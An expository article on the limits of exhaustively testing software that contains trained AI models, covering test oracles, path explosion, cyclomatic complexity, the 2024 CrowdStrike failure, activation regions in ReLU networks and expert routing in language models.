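# Why AI components inside larger software systems cannot be tested exhaustively, and what can be done instead

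## What testing and verification mean when a program calls an AI model

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether it behaves as it should. Engineers cannot run every case for any but the smallest programs, so they run some and draw conclusions about the rest. Many programs now leave part of their work to a trained model. A bank's software may use one to flag suspicious payments, and a car's may use one to find the lane markings in a camera image. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) describes these as software systems "containing ML-trained components" (ML is machine learning). The trained part is the AI component. The host program is the conventional code around it that prepares its input, calls it and acts on its output.

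### Tests, specifications and oracles

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines testing as stimulating a system and observing its response. The stimulus includes the value a tester types in, configuration settings, database contents, the state of attached devices and anything else that can alter what the program does. Two runs with the same typed input are therefore different tests if the database has changed between them.

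A test then needs a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the response is right. Barr and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. For a program that squares its input, the oracle is a single line of code that multiplies the input by itself and compares the result with the program's output. Other oracles include an earlier version of the same software, or a person reading the output. The weakest kind only detects crashes. An oracle may also be partial, meaning that it can check only some of the tests.

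The oracle checks the software's behaviour against a specification, which is a statement of what the software must do. In *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) say a specification should be precise enough that nobody can disagree about whether a particular behaviour is acceptable. "Add two integers" is not precise enough. In Java, adding 1 to the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, gives −2,147,483,648. Whether this is a bug depends on whether the specification calls for the mathematical sum or the sum as Java defines it.

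Verification means showing that software meets its specification, while validation means checking that it meets its users' real needs. A program can pass one and fail the other because specifications can contain mistakes. Some writers use "verification" more narrowly to mean proving a program correct, as Niklaus Wirth does with "program verification" in *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970), the report of a 1969 NATO conference in Rome. This is now usually called formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a property holds for all inputs in a stated range, without running the program on each one. Verification in the broad sense includes both proof and testing.

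Testing can accept a faulty program because the fault may lie in a case that nobody ran, while many automated analyses reject sound programs. Pezzè and Young distinguish correctness, which is consistency with the specification in all circumstances, from reliability, which is the likelihood of correct behaviour in expected use. They hold that software almost never achieves correctness against a nontrivial specification. A team whose program has passed ten thousand tests may have good evidence that it is reliable, but the team has shown that it is correct only if those tests covered every possible case or if some further argument covers the rest.

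The word "testing" causes confusion when applied to AI components. According to Marijan and Gotlieb, machine-learning researchers test a model by estimating how accurately it predicts on a set of examples, while software testers examine how the whole system behaves, including how the model interacts with other parts. If a model labels 98 per cent of its test examples correctly, that figure is a test result in the researchers' sense, but it doesn't measure how the host program handles the other 2 per cent.

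### Three senses of exhaustive testing

Exhaustive testing means running every case, but the term is ambiguous unless we specify whether a case is an input, an execution path or a sequence of states. These sets of cases can differ enormously, even for the same code.

Even a simple function can have too many inputs to test exhaustively. Pezzè and Young use the example of a Java function that returns the sum of two 32-bit integers. Each integer has 2^32 possible values, so the function has 2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At one test per nanosecond, testing them all would take roughly 585 years. (They print 10^21 inputs and 30,000 years, but the error doesn't affect their point.) Passing every test would prove the function correct, which they call a "proof by cases".

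An execution path is one possible sequence of instructions through a program from start to finish, and the outcome of each branch determines which path a run takes. The sum function has no branches, so it has exactly one path, and a single test runs it. Suppose the programmer typed a multiplication sign instead of a plus sign, and the tester tries 2 and 2. The output is 4, so the oracle accepts it. Testing is then exhaustive in the sense of paths, but the function is still wrong for nearly every other pair of numbers.

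Most code has more than one path. *The Impossibility of Complete Testing* (Kaner, 2007) describes a routine for the chi-square function, a standard tool in statistics, that uses one formula when a particular input is 1, another when it is above 1 but below 100, and a third from 100 upwards. A tester who has not read the code has no reason to try 100. Three formulas are few enough to test one by one, but programs with more branches, and especially those with loops, soon have too many paths to test them all.

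The third sense applies to programs that keep information in memory between inputs. This information is the program's state, and the same input can have different effects in different states. Kaner describes an office telephone system he helped program. Each phone could have ten calls on hold and stored them in memory with room for twenty. The programmers had overlooked that a caller on hold might hang up. When one did, the call correctly disappeared from the display, but its entry stayed in memory. The phone cleared this memory whenever it became idle, so the leftover entries normally did no harm.

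The phone crashed only if eleven callers hung up while on hold and the user then put ten more calls on hold, all without the phone becoming idle. That made 21 entries in a space for 20. Stockbrokers trying out an early version triggered the crash on their busiest days. Shorter tests were unlikely to find the fault, because the phone could handle ten calls on hold, and a caller who hung up while on hold appeared to leave the system cleanly. Testers commonly reset a system between tests so that one test does not affect the next. This phone reset itself whenever it became idle, which erased the evidence of the fault.

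If the user puts each caller on hold by pressing a button, the failing run needs 21 calls to arrive, 21 answers, 21 presses of that button and 11 callers hanging up, for a total of 74 events. If these are the only four kinds of event, there are 4^74, or about 3.6 × 10^44, sequences of 74 events. Many are impossible, since nobody can answer a call that has not arrived, but far too many remain to test. The sum function, by contrast, keeps no state, so the order of the calls to it makes no difference.

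### What a trained model is

*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines a model as the learned artefact that encodes decision or prediction logic. Most current models are neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common function leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant −3 turns the inputs 4 and 1 into 8 − 1 − 3 = 4 and outputs 4. It turns the inputs 1 and 1 into 2 − 1 − 3 = −2 and outputs 0. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer. Programmers write the code that does this arithmetic, but a training procedure sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce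 the network's error on a large collection of examples. A large model has billions of weights, and no line of its code contains the rule by which it tells one kind of email from another.

A language model is a neural network that works on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each a number. The network takes the whole sequence so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding code picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. This repeats until the network produces a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes about 200 runs of the network. Each run depends on the tokens picked before it, so one different pick early on can change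 the rest of the reply.

A network with fixed weights computes the same function every time, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Marijan and Gotlieb are therefore too broad in treating non-determinism, meaning different outputs from the same input, as intrinsic to machine learning. The variation in a language model's replies comes mostly from random sampling, which the host program can often turn off. Doing so makes a test repeatable but doesn't reduce the number of possible inputs.

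### Where the model sits in the host program

The same kind of model can do different jobs in a larger program. In a perception module, it turns raw sensor data into a description that the rest of the code can use, such as turning a camera image into a list of objects and their distances. Conventional code then uses the list to decide whether to brake. As a feedback controller, the model receives a machine's current condition, such as its speed and position, and returns a command. The command changes the machine's condition, which becomes the next input, so an error at one step changes the input to every later step.

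A classifier assigns its input to one of a fixed set of categories. If the host program uses this label to choose a branch, the model's output determines which code runs next. When a language model can call tools, its output also influences which functions run, in what order and how many times. The host program gives the model a list of functions, such as a database search or a payment, and the model's text can name one and give the values to pass to it. The host program runs that function, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the host program stops it.

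The running example is an invented refund service, simple enough to analyse in full. A shop has a host program of about 1,000 lines. When a customer emails, the host program looks up the order, passes the text of the email to a language model and asks the model for one of five labels (full refund, partial refund, replacement, refusal, or referral to staff) and a whole-dollar amount from 0 to 500. It then acts on the label by paying out money, sending a new item, writing a refusal or putting the case in a queue for staff.

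All three senses of exhaustive testing apply to this service. Testing every input would mean testing every email a customer could write, combined with every order it could concern. Testing every path would mean following every route through the 1,000 lines of code. Testing every sequence of states would include cases where a customer writes again after the refund has gone through, or where a couple each send an email about the same broken kettle. There are too many possible emails to test, but the host program accepts only 5 × 501 = 2,505 different answers from the model. The specification "Never refund more than the customer paid" is precise enough to check with one line of code, but "Choose the right label for this email" is much harder to turn into an oracle.

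### Dijkstra's remark

In the best-known statement about the limits of testing, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing a program can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He drew this conclusion from an argument about hardware. His university had a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, which makes 2^54 possible multiplications, about 1.8 × 10^16. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for.

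Dijkstra's remark is too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a later essay on it, notes that running a function on every input proves it correct if the set of inputs is finite. Dijkstra's own example has 2^54 cases, which is a finite number, so the obstacle there is time.

A more serious disagreement came from the American computer scientist Alan Perlis. Buxton and Randell record him arguing at the Rome conference that much of the complexity of programs is spurious, and that a number of well-studied test cases "will exhaust the testing problem". For Perlis, the difficulty was finding the right cases. The next entry in the report is a shorter version of Dijkstra's remark. Perlis's position depends on having some reason to believe that the chosen cases represent all the others. The chi-square routine suggests that this reason has to come from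 knowledge of the code, since someone who has read it knows to try 100.

Dijkstra similarly argued that while we treat a mechanism as a black box, sampling cannot convince us that it is correct. He concluded that the only hope is to look inside, and that programmers should build programs whose structure makes it possible to demonstrate that they are correct. This matters more as programs grow. If each of N components has a chance p of being correct, the chance that the whole program is correct is something like p^N. With p = 0.99 and 100 components, that is about 0.37. Here p is the chance that a component is right for every input, which is a far stricter standard than 99 per cent accuracy on a set of examples.

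Dijkstra's advice suits the refund service's 1,000 lines, which a programmer wrote and can restructure. It is less clear how to apply it to the model those lines call, whose weights can be inspected but were produced by training. What can tests and proofs establish about a program that contains such a component, and how should engineers build the program so that untested cases can do only limited harm?

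## How the number of execution paths outgrows any test budget

Even without the language model, the refund service's 1,000 lines of conventional code may have more execution paths than anyone could run. To count paths, engineers draw a program as a control-flow graph. Each node is a block of instructions that always run together, and an arrow from one node to another means the second block can run straight after the first. An execution path is a route from the graph's single start node to its single exit node. A two-way branch is a node with two arrows leaving it.

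Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, count execution paths to argue that scientists who rely on software cannot know the full pattern of its errors. They estimate, without citing measurements, that real software has about one two-way branch for every ten lines. Each branch doubles the number of paths, so a program of M lines with a two-way branch every N lines has 2^(M/N) paths. A 1,000-line program with a branch every ten lines has 2^100 paths, or about 1.27 × 10^30.

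At one test per second, running every path through the thousand-line program would take about 4 × 10^22 years, roughly three trillion times the age of the universe. Computer scientists call this exponential growth in the number of paths path explosion. *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019) calls it the "path-complexity catastrophe". A thousand lines is also a very short program. *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, also by Symons and Horner, cites the Boeing 777's flight software as an example of a system with about a million lines, for which the formula gives about 10^30,000 paths.

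Their figures for a smaller program contain an error. By their formula, a 300-line program has 2^30 paths, which they give as roughly 10^8, and they conclude that 300 lines is about the most anyone could test in five to ten years. In fact 2^30 is about 10^9, and testing that many paths at one per second would take 34 years. Ten years would be enough for 2^28 paths, or 280 lines. The correction lowers their limit by only 20 lines because the number of paths doubles with every 10 lines.

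### When the formula holds

The count of 2^(M/N) is right only if the branches follow one another and every combination of outcomes is possible. *Automatically Computing Path Complexity of Programs* (Bang, Aydin and Bultan) compares different ways to arrange K if-else statements. There are 2^K paths if the statements come one after another, but only K + 1 if each sits inside one outcome of the one before.

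An else-if chain has this nested form. Suppose the refund service compares the customer's country with a list of 100 countries, one at a time, and stops at the first match. These 100 branches give 101 paths, one for each country and one for no match, so 101 tests would run them all.

Most programs mix the two arrangements. Suppose the 1,000 lines consist of 20 stages in sequence, and each stage is a chain of five comparisons. The program still has 100 branches, but each stage has six ways through it, so there are 6^20 paths, or about 3.7 × 10^15. This is smaller than 2^100 by a factor of more than 10^14, but running them all would still take 116 years at a million tests per second.

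Conditions that depend on each other also reduce the count. If a program checks whether x is over 10 and then whether x is over 5, its graph has four paths. Every number over 10 is also over 5, so only three of those paths can run. Testers call the fourth path infeasible. In some programs, nearly all the paths are infeasible. If a program compares one unchanging number with 100 different thresholds in turn, the graph has 2^100 paths, but the thresholds divide the number line into 101 intervals. The program takes the same path for every number in an interval, so only 101 paths can run.

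The size of the input also limits the number of feasible paths. A deterministic program that always starts in the same state takes exactly one path for each input, so it cannot have more feasible paths than inputs. If its only input is a 32-bit integer, it has at most 2^32 feasible paths, or about 4.3 billion, however many lines it has. At a million tests per second, a computer could try every input in 72 minutes. Symons and Horner respond to the suggestion that testers count inputs instead of paths by arguing that, in the most general case, they would need to test as many inputs as there are paths. This is true of programs with large inputs, but it overlooks how much a small input reduces the testing needed. To have 2^100 feasible paths, a program needs at least 100 bits of input. Thirteen 8-bit characters are enough, and most emails to the refund service are longer.

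Even when a program has few feasible paths, random tests may miss one of them. Bultan's *Software Complexity, Path Complexity, and Branch Selectivity* describes a short Java program that reads an integer, stops if it is negative, and otherwise divides it by 5 and drops the remainder. The program fails if the result is 7. Only the integers from 35 to 39 cause the failure, so random 32-bit integers would trigger it about once in 860 million tries. A later branch checks whether a variable that always holds 3 differs from 0, so one side of that branch can never run.

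Loops increase the number of paths. If the body of a loop contains one two-way branch, there are 2 paths for one pass through the loop, 4 for two passes and about a million for 20. A loop that may run anywhere from 0 to 20 times has 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151 paths. If the code sets no limit on the number of passes, the number of paths in the graph is also unlimited. Symons and Horner leave loops out of their formula because they would only make the total larger.

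### Faster tests and more machines

Computers can run tests much faster than one per second. Symons and Horner reply that the test harness, the program that runs the tests, must itself be tested, and that nobody has a general way to produce harnesses automatically. Their first point is weak because a harness may be little more than a loop and a comparison, and a team can try it on programs with known faults. However, the harness also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether each output is correct, and 10^30 tests require 10^30 correct judgements.

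In their 2019 paper, Symons and Horner imagine fully automated testing limited only by the speed of light. If each result has to travel one metre, a test takes about 3 × 10^-9 seconds, and running 2^100 tests would take about 1.3 × 10^14 years, or nearly 10,000 times the present age of the universe. Faster testing helps little because every extra branch doubles the number of tests. Testing a million times faster would allow only about 20 more branches in the same time, or 200 more lines of code.

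A better objection is that tests could run in parallel on many machines. Symons and Horner concede in their first paper that for some software a large enough parallel machine could, in theory, run every test in the time it takes to run one. They argue that this will not work in general, partly because some programs, such as large climate simulators, compute each step from the steps before it, so a single run cannot be split into parts that run in parallel. This limits how quickly one test can finish, but separate machines can still run separate tests.

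Their other reason is that the time needed to collect the results grows without limit as the number of machines grows. If M machines report to one place from an average distance d, they estimate this time at about Md/c, where c is the speed of light. But the formula applies to reports sent one at a time, each after the previous one has arrived. Signals can travel at the same time, and machines can combine their results in pairs, then combine those pairs, and so on, so even 2^100 results would need only 100 rounds.

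A program with 100 two-way branches in sequence can have 2^100 execution paths. A machine that runs a billion tests per second completes about 3.2 × 10^17 tests in ten years, so testing every path in that time would take about four trillion such machines. One more branch would double that number. Parallel testing can therefore raise the limit by some tens of branches, which helps with a small program but not with one of ordinary size.

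Some engineers avoid the problem by keeping the number of paths small. According to Symons and Horner, typical pacemaker software has very few paths by design, because an untested path might trigger a dangerous heart rhythm. In other systems, engineers can leave some paths untested because the system will never need them. For example, they don't need to test how a car's airbag controller behaves above 300 miles per hour, although its behavior at that speed is then unknown.

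### Cyclomatic complexity and branch coverage

Engineers often measure code by its cyclomatic complexity, which is easy to confuse with the number of paths but can be much smaller. Thomas McCabe introduced this measure in 1976. It is the number of linearly independent paths, meaning the length of the longest list of paths in which each path uses at least one arrow that no earlier path on the list has used. For a single connected graph, this number is E − N + 2, where E is the number of arrows and N the number of nodes. Bang and colleagues apply the formula to a Java method (Java's term for a function) that checks whether a range of positions fits inside an array. Its graph has 11 arrows and 9 nodes, which gives a cyclomatic complexity of 4. The method also has 4 paths, but the two numbers need not be equal.

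Branch coverage is the share of branch outcomes that a test suite has exercised. For 100 independent if-else statements in sequence, two tests are enough for full branch coverage, one that makes every condition true and one that makes every condition false. These tests leave 2^100 − 2 paths untested. Bang and colleagues note that cyclomatic complexity gives an upper bound on the smallest number of tests needed for full branch coverage, so it is useful for estimating the effort involved.

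The following table compares the three measures for 100 branches or loops, assuming every combination of outcomes is feasible. For loops, n is the length of the longest path counted.

| Arrangement | Fewest tests for full branch coverage | Cyclomatic complexity | Paths in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 if-else statements in sequence | 2 | 101 | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Else-if chain of 100 comparisons | 101 | 101 | 101 |
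| 100 loops in sequence | 1 | 101 | No limit; grows in proportion to n^100 |
| 100 nested loops | 1 | 101 | No limit; grows exponentially with n |

Cyclomatic complexity is the same in every row, so it cannot show how hard it is to test every path. Bultan reproduces the risk bands from a 2008 presentation by McCabe, which rate a procedure as simple and low-risk if it scores 10 or less and as "untestable" if it scores above 50. On this scale the chain of 100 comparisons is untestable, although 101 tests run every path in it. Nine if-else statements in sequence have 512 paths but score 10, which counts as simple.

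Engineers also try to test every logical function of a system at least once. Symons and Horner estimate that a logical function often contains about 10 two-way branches. If the 10 branches are independent and in sequence, a single test runs only one of the function's 1,024 paths.

### Measuring how fast paths multiply

When a program has loops, the number of paths may be infinite, so Bang and colleagues count the paths up to a given length and measure how quickly the count grows with that length. *Metrinome*, by Bessler, Cordova and colleagues, extends this method to C programs. A good example from the paper is a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by subtracting the smaller from the larger until the two are equal.

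One pass through the function's loop takes four steps in the graph. The function checks whether the numbers differ, checks which is larger, subtracts one from the other and returns to the top of the loop. The subtraction can go either way, so the number of paths doubles every four steps. It grows like 2^(n/4), or about 1.19^n, where n is the number of steps. The graph has 2,047 paths of up to 42 steps and about 2.1 billion of up to 122 steps.

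The pattern is harder to see in larger graphs, so the software finds the growth rate with algebra. It writes the graph as a matrix T, which has a 1 in row i and column j if an arrow runs from node i to node j, and a 0 otherwise. The nth power of T gives the number of routes of exactly n steps between each pair of nodes. An extra arrow from the exit node to itself keeps shorter paths in the total. The growth rate depends on the roots of the polynomial det(I − zT), where I is the identity matrix. For the greatest-common-divisor function, this polynomial is (1 − z)(1 − 2z^4). Its smallest positive root is 2^(−1/4), or about 0.84, and the growth rate is 1 divided by this root, or about 1.19.

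Bang and colleagues ran their tool on about 177,000 methods from the Java 7 development kit and 34 Apache libraries. About 60 per cent of the methods had one path, and another 29 per cent had a fixed number greater than one. The number of paths grew as a power of the path length in about 6 per cent of methods and exponentially in about 5 per cent. Nearly nine in ten methods had no more than 100 paths, so a team could plausibly test most methods path by path.

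Whole programs are still hard to test, because the tool treats a call to another method as a single step. When methods run one after another, their path counts multiply. Ten methods with eight paths each give 8^10 = 2^30 paths, as many as Symons and Horner's formula gives for 300 lines.

Bessler and colleagues tested whether these growth rates predict what happens in practice. They used KLEE, a program that generates tests by symbolic execution. KLEE runs code on symbols instead of particular numbers, records the conditions that each path places on the input, and uses a solver to check whether any input can meet them. This lets it discard paths that no input can follow, which a count based only on the graph would include. The researchers ran KLEE on 29 C functions to increasing depths and fitted a curve to the number of paths it found.

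For 22 of the 29 functions, the predicted kind of growth (constant, a particular power or exponential) matched what KLEE found. For the other seven, the prediction was too high. Computing the prediction was on average 49 times faster than running KLEE. Two exponentials counted as a match even if their bases differed. For the greatest-common-divisor function, the graph gives 1.19^n, while KLEE's results fit 1.41^n. The bases differ because KLEE measures path length in branches instead of steps. Each pass through the loop contains two branches, so the number of paths doubles every two branches and grows like 2^(n/2), which is about 1.41^n.

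One of the seven overestimates was for a function that checks whether a number reads the same backwards. Its loop removes one decimal digit per pass, and the graph sets no limit on the number of passes, so the predicted number of paths keeps growing. KLEE found only 11 paths, because a 32-bit integer has at most ten digits and the loop can run from 0 to 10 times. The error was much larger for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, where the number of paths was predicted to grow exponentially but KLEE found that it grew in proportion to depth. The graph therefore gives a safe upper limit that may be far above the number of paths that can run. The longest of the 29 functions had only 62 lines, so the experiment does not show how large the gap is in a full-sized program.

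### Why running every path would not be enough

A program can still be wrong after a team has tested every path. For example, a function that should add two numbers but multiplies them has only one path, and it passes a test with 2 and 2 because both operations give 4. One path can handle billions of inputs, and full path coverage requires testing only one of those inputs.

Path testing also tends to miss branches that the programmer forgot to write. If the refund service doesn't check that a refund is at most the price paid, its graph has no path for that check. A team could run every path without ever trying a refund that is too large. Symons and Horner treat testing every path as a way to learn the full pattern of a program's errors, but even if someone could test every path, some errors could go undetected.

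### Is software different from the rest of science?

Scientists do not test every case of a natural law either. In *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, the philosopher Nicola Angius (2014) raises this point against Symons and Horner's claim that software sets a new kind of limit on knowledge. Angius accepts their main argument but compares untested paths with the old problem of enumerative induction, inferring that something holds in all cases because it has held in the observed ones. A physicist who measures some falling bodies and states a law for all of them also goes beyond the evidence.

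In *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, Horner and Symons (2014) respond mainly to his claim that effective methods for finding software errors already exist, such as static analysers, which examine code without running it. They do not discuss induction by name. They agree that static analysers find certain classes of error, but argue that they cannot account for branches whose outcomes depend on values that arise only when the program runs. They also accept that mathematical checking of models works, but note that its results concern the model of the program.

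Symons and Horner's first paper suggests a more direct answer to Angius. It points out that Newton's theory of motion contains no branches, so the theory has one path by their measure. The important difference is in the reason for generalising from a sample. If a spring stretches 2 centimetres under a 1-kilogram weight and 4 under a 2-kilogram weight, it is reasonable to expect about 3 under 1.5 kilograms. But Kaner's chi-square routine switches to a different formula at 100, so correct results at 98 and 99 are a poor guide to the result at 100.

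Angius is right that no sample proves a general claim in either field, but Symons and Horner are also right that branches weaken a common reason for trusting the untested cases between tested ones. The difference is one of degree, since nature also has abrupt changes, such as water freezing. But a program can easily have thousands of branches, and nothing requires it to behave similarly on both sides of a branch. Symons and Horner also doubt that ordinary statistical sampling can make up for this.

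The other commentator, Giuseppe Primiero, suggested that laws of nature describe what people can know about the world, while code describes what a particular user can do with it. Horner and Symons dispute that the limit depends on the user. A program's path count is often a definite number and is the same for everyone, even though the location of the errors remains unknown.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

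On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released an update to its Falcon sensor, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. The update crashed millions of Windows devices worldwide (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a case the company had never tested. The update contained configuration data and no new code. The company describes this data as separate from the sensor's AI models, so this was a failure of conventional software.

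The data consisted of patterns that the sensor compares with activity on the computer. In February 2024, CrowdStrike had introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. When a field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, the sensor did not need to read a value for it. The 21st field contained a wildcard in all the company's tests and in the first patterns it sent to customers, so the mismatch had no visible effect.

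One of the two new patterns in the July update had a specific criterion in the 21st field. The sensor looked for the 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed too.

CrowdStrike's automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, which staff had chosen to represent expected use. Staff also selected the pattern data by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field every time. The company ran a stress test too, but with a pattern designed to match any value. Before release, a separate program checked the July patterns against the definition, which had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values.

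The code that read the list also had no bounds check, a branch that compares the requested position with the length of the list. A path coverage report could not have listed this branch as untested, because the branch did not exist.

Path explosion does not explain why CrowdStrike missed the fault. If each of the 21 fields can hold either a wildcard or a specific criterion, there are 2^21 combinations, or about 2.1 million. But it takes only 21 tests to try a specific criterion in each field, and one of them would have read the missing value. CrowdStrike has since added tests of this kind for every field, along with a bounds check and a build-time check on the number of fields. It also now releases new patterns in stages, so it can withdraw a faulty one before it reaches every machine.

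## Whether a neural network has execution paths in the same sense

A neural network runs as code, so path explosion might seem to apply to it automatically. A closely related problem is state-space explosion, the rapid growth in the number of situations a system can be in. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) lists it among the obstacles to assuring vehicles that rely on machine learning.

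Anyone who extends the argument from programs to networks has to defend three claims: that exhaustive testing must try every case in which the network behaves differently, that the number of these cases grows exponentially with the size of the network, and that the cases cannot be grouped so that one test covers many.

### One path through the code

Taken literally, the argument about execution paths fails for neural networks. In a feed-forward network, data passes through the layers once, from first to last, and the loops in the code repeat the same number of times for every input because the numbers of layers and units are fixed. The network runs nearly the same instructions on a photograph of a cat as on a photograph of a lorry, so a single test can reach every statement. A language model repeats the calculation for each token of its reply, so its path depends mostly on the length of the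 text.

The step that replaces a unit's negative total with zero is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A programmer could write it as an if-else statement, which would give the network one two-way branch per unit. But most processors have an instruction that returns the larger of two numbers, and code that uses it needs no branch. A network with 300 of these units could therefore have up to 2^300 execution paths if written with if-else statements and a single path if written with that instruction, although both versions return the same output for every input.

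The number of execution paths depends on how the code is written, so two programs that compute the same function can have very different numbers of paths. This is true of conventional software too, since programmers can often replace a branch with arithmetic. A fair comparison requires counting something that does not depend on how the code is written.

### Switching units as branches

The usual analogue of an execution path is the activation pattern, which records which units are on (have a positive total) and which are off for a given input. A network with k units has 2^k conceivable patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units, so it has 2^300 conceivable patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

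A network's activation pattern, meaning which of its units are on, corresponds to a program's execution path. Units that are on pass their totals along and the others output zero, so for a given pattern the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The inputs that share a pattern form a region, and the same formula gives the output everywhere in that region.

However, the number of patterns that can occur may be far below 2^k. The earlier unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant −3 is on when 2x − y is more than 3, so the line 2x − y = 3 divides the plane of inputs into an "on" side and an "off" side. Ten such units in one layer give ten lines, and all inputs within a region between the lines produce the same pattern. The first line cuts the plane into 2 regions. Each later line can cross each earlier one at most once, so the second line adds at most 2 regions, the third at most 3 and the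 tenth at most 10. The total is at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56. Ten units have 1,024 conceivable patterns, so at least 968 of them are the equivalent of infeasible paths, because no input can produce them.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the number of regions for one layer of m units with n inputs as C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,n), where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. This holds if the boundaries are in general position, as randomly chosen ones would be. With 10 units and 2 inputs, the formula gives 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, as before.

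When there are many more units than inputs, the sum is close to m^n/n!. Doubling the number of units in a large two-input network then multiplies the number of regions by about four, which is far slower than exponential growth. But when there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum is exactly 2^m, so ten units with ten inputs produce all 1,024 patterns.

Regions are harder to count in networks with several layers. The boundary of a unit in a later layer can bend wherever it meets the boundary of an earlier unit, so it can cut the input space into more regions than a straight boundary would. The largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers.

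### How many patterns occur

Hanin and Rolnick studied the average number of regions in a network instead of the maximum. For networks with random weights, under conditions that limit how steeply the units respond to the input and how tightly their constants cluster, they proved that the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (T × units)^n/n!, where T is a number set by those conditions. The formula does not include the number of layers.

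Training might break the conditions, so they also counted regions during training. They tried to push the count up by giving networks tasks that benefit from many regions. One network had 96 units in three layers and learned arbitrary labels for random points in a plane. The formula 96^2/2 predicts 4,608 regions, compared with 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28, conceivable patterns. The count rose as the network memorised more points, but only to a small multiple of its starting value. With the largest number of points, training failed.

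Other researchers have counted every region within a bounded set of inputs. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) does this for two small trained networks, the ones with 15 and 20 units in the table below. The larger networks come from *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020). The fourth column shows the one-layer formula's result for comparison, although the networks with 15, 3,057 and 3,822 units have several layers.

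| Inputs | ReLU units | Conceivable patterns | Most regions with all units in one layer | Regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 32,768 | 121 | 41 |
| 2 | 20 | about 1 million | 211 | 91 |
| 2 | 500 | about 10^150 | 125,251 | 4,339 |
| 2 | 500 | about 10^150 | 125,251 | 16,760 |
| 2 | 1,000 | about 10^301 | 500,501 | 192,709 |
| 3 | 3,057 | about 10^920 | about 4.8 billion | 462,833 |
| 3 | 3,822 | about 10^1,150 | about 9.3 billion | 236,062 |

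A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how many regions it has. The network with 3,822 units has about half as many regions as the one with 3,057, and the two networks with 500 units differ by a factor of nearly four.

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, which describe the distance, direction and speed of two aircraft. If they followed Hanin and Rolnick's rule of thumb, each would have roughly 300^5/5!, or about 20 billion, regions. At a million tests per second, testing one input in each region would take less than six hours, provided somebody had already found those inputs. The estimate is rough, because the rule describes averages and these are particular trained networks, but 20 billion regions would be a manageable number, unlike 2 × 10^90.

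The improvement applies only to networks with few inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and for a 96-unit network that reads such images, Hanin and Rolnick's upper limit reverts to 2^96 regions per unit of volume. They did train networks on images of handwritten digits, but they counted regions only along lines and planes through the 784-dimensional space. A plane can cross few regions even if the whole space contains an enormous number, so their experiments do not show that the total is below the exponential limit for images or text.

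Later theory gives some reason to expect fewer regions. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) finds that regions tend to be less dense in networks that learn low-dimensional representations, which reduce the input to a few underlying features. It also links low density to robustness against small changes in the input. How the density changes during training remains an open problem. Many current language models pose a more basic difficulty because they use smooth functions instead of ReLUs. Their units have no sharp point where they switch on, so there are no activation patterns to count.

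### Expert routing and token sequences

Some language models contain something close to a conventional branch. In a mixture-of-experts model, certain layers hold many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token, and only those with the highest scores run. If the router picks k of the E experts in a layer, there are C(E,k) possible selections for that layer. With L such layers, there are up to C(E,k)^L combinations for each token.

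OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, has 36 layers with 128 experts each, and its routers pick 4 experts per layer. That gives C(128,4) = 10,668,000 choices in each layer and 10,668,000^36, or about 10^253, across all 36 layers.

Like 2^k, this is only an upper limit. With sampling switched off, the model cannot use more combinations than there are input texts, just as a program cannot have more feasible paths than inputs. Its vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so texts must be at least 48 tokens long for there to be 10^253 of them. Routers may also use some combinations more than others and leave some unused.

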